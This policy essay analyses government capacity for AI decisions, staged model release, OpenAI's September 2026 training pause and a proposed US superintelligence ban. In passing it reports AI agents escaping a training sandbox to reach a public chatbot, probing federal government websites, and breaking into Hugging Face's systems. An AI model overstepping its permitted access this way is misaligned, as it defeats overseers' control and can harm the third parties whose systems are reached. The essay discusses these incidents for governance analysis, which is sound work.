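If the workload rises faster than a government can train people, the government has to build its capacity early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. They also recommend starting work now on institutions for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings, and explaining the issues to decision-makers so they need less time to catch up later. They accept that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but expect the speed of human thought and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks.

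Britain's influenza strategy shows that officials can prepare carefully for the wrong problem. A plan for digital rights written in 2026 could likewise look naive by 2030. Governments also lose capacity when trained officials leave. If a third of the scenario's twelve officials leave each year, the government has to train four replacements annually to keep twelve.

These objections are stronger against detailed plans than against general ones. Training officials to decide within limits, naming stand-ins and drafting emergency contracts would also help in a flood or an epidemic. If each of the twelve officials cost £100,000 a year, the team would cost £1.2 million a year, and they could do other work between crises. The team would be worth the cost even to a government that thinks very fast AI progress is unlikely.

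An exercise could test whether early preparation is necessary. Officials new to the subject would receive realistic cases, and experienced colleagues would mark their answers. If the newcomers became reliable within two weeks, the government could wait to prepare, but if they needed six months, it would have to start early unless its workload was growing slowly.

### Releasing models in stages

The government could also try to reduce the number of decisions it faces. In the version of the scenario where officials can take only half of the decisions, cutting the load from 150 to 90 decisions a week would lower utilization from 125% to 75%. Raising the delegated share from 50% to 70% would have the same effect.

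Staged release is the mildest way to do this. A company first gives a powerful model to selected partners, who use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and opens it to others later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help people who protect computer systems more than people who attack them. Staged release is meant to lengthen that window.

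Staged release mostly postpones decisions, which is worth doing only if somebody uses the time. The people who repair open-source software have been falling further behind this autumn, so a longer window may only add to their backlog. Staged release also favours the chosen partners, and it stops working once a rival offers a comparable model to everyone.

A more basic objection is that some of the danger arises before a model is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and restricting customers' access would not have prevented that.

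The case for staged release would be stronger if partners fixed most of the serious flaws before the wider launch. Companies could publish the share fixed by then for each release, and use it to decide how long to give partners next time.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

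OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge. Three days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

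Training resumed eleven days after the incident, which was long enough to repair a known fault but far too short to train officials or pass a law. If one company's models accounted for a third of the 150 weekly decisions in the scenario, halting its work for eleven days would postpone about 80 decisions at most.

Pausing alone is also expensive, and competitors may not follow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that, after an earlier two-week pause in part of the company's training, its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. President Trump objects for a different reason. Condon quotes him saying that the United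 States leads China "by a lot" and will not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI has since proposed limits that all the leading companies would share. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and show that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This would make holding back less of a disadvantage, but the companies need a common way to measure AI's abilities.

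One suggestion is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into different units, called tokens. Suppose two models predict whole words equally well, but one splits each word into more tokens. Each of its tokens is then easier to predict on average, so that model appears closer to the limit. Measuring the error per letter would mostly solve this, but it would not establish which score is dangerous.

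Repeated pauses would be a good method if incidents became rarer after each pause and competitors adopted similar rules. The case for a legal limit would be stronger if the same kinds of failure kept happening or rivals used each pause to get ahead.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years.

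The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

This is the only one of the three measures that would delay the load until the government had the capacity to handle it. But a president or Congress could manipulate the condition, either by leaving posts unfilled to lengthen the pause or by declaring a small department fully staffed to shorten it. A better condition would be a test of the department's work, such as whether it can review ten models to an agreed standard within a set time.

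The fixed threshold would also go out of date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could in five years match a 10²⁵-operation model with roughly 4 × 10²² operations, well below the limit. The definition of superintelligence, by contrast, is too broad. Today's models already match people at so many tasks that a prosecutor could argue the definition covers some of these models.

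Trump's objection about China applies more strongly to a permanent ban than to an eleven-day pause. The sponsors answer that the United States should seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Until other countries agreed, the ban would limit American companies most. It would also delay benefits, including tools for defending computer systems.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. A ban would be easier to justify if the most capable models kept escaping their limits despite better containment, or if developers could no longer tell how a model would behave outside a test. Justifying a ban would also require evidence that inspectors could detect large training runs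 abroad, because if only careful countries obeyed it, the most dangerous work could be left to the others.
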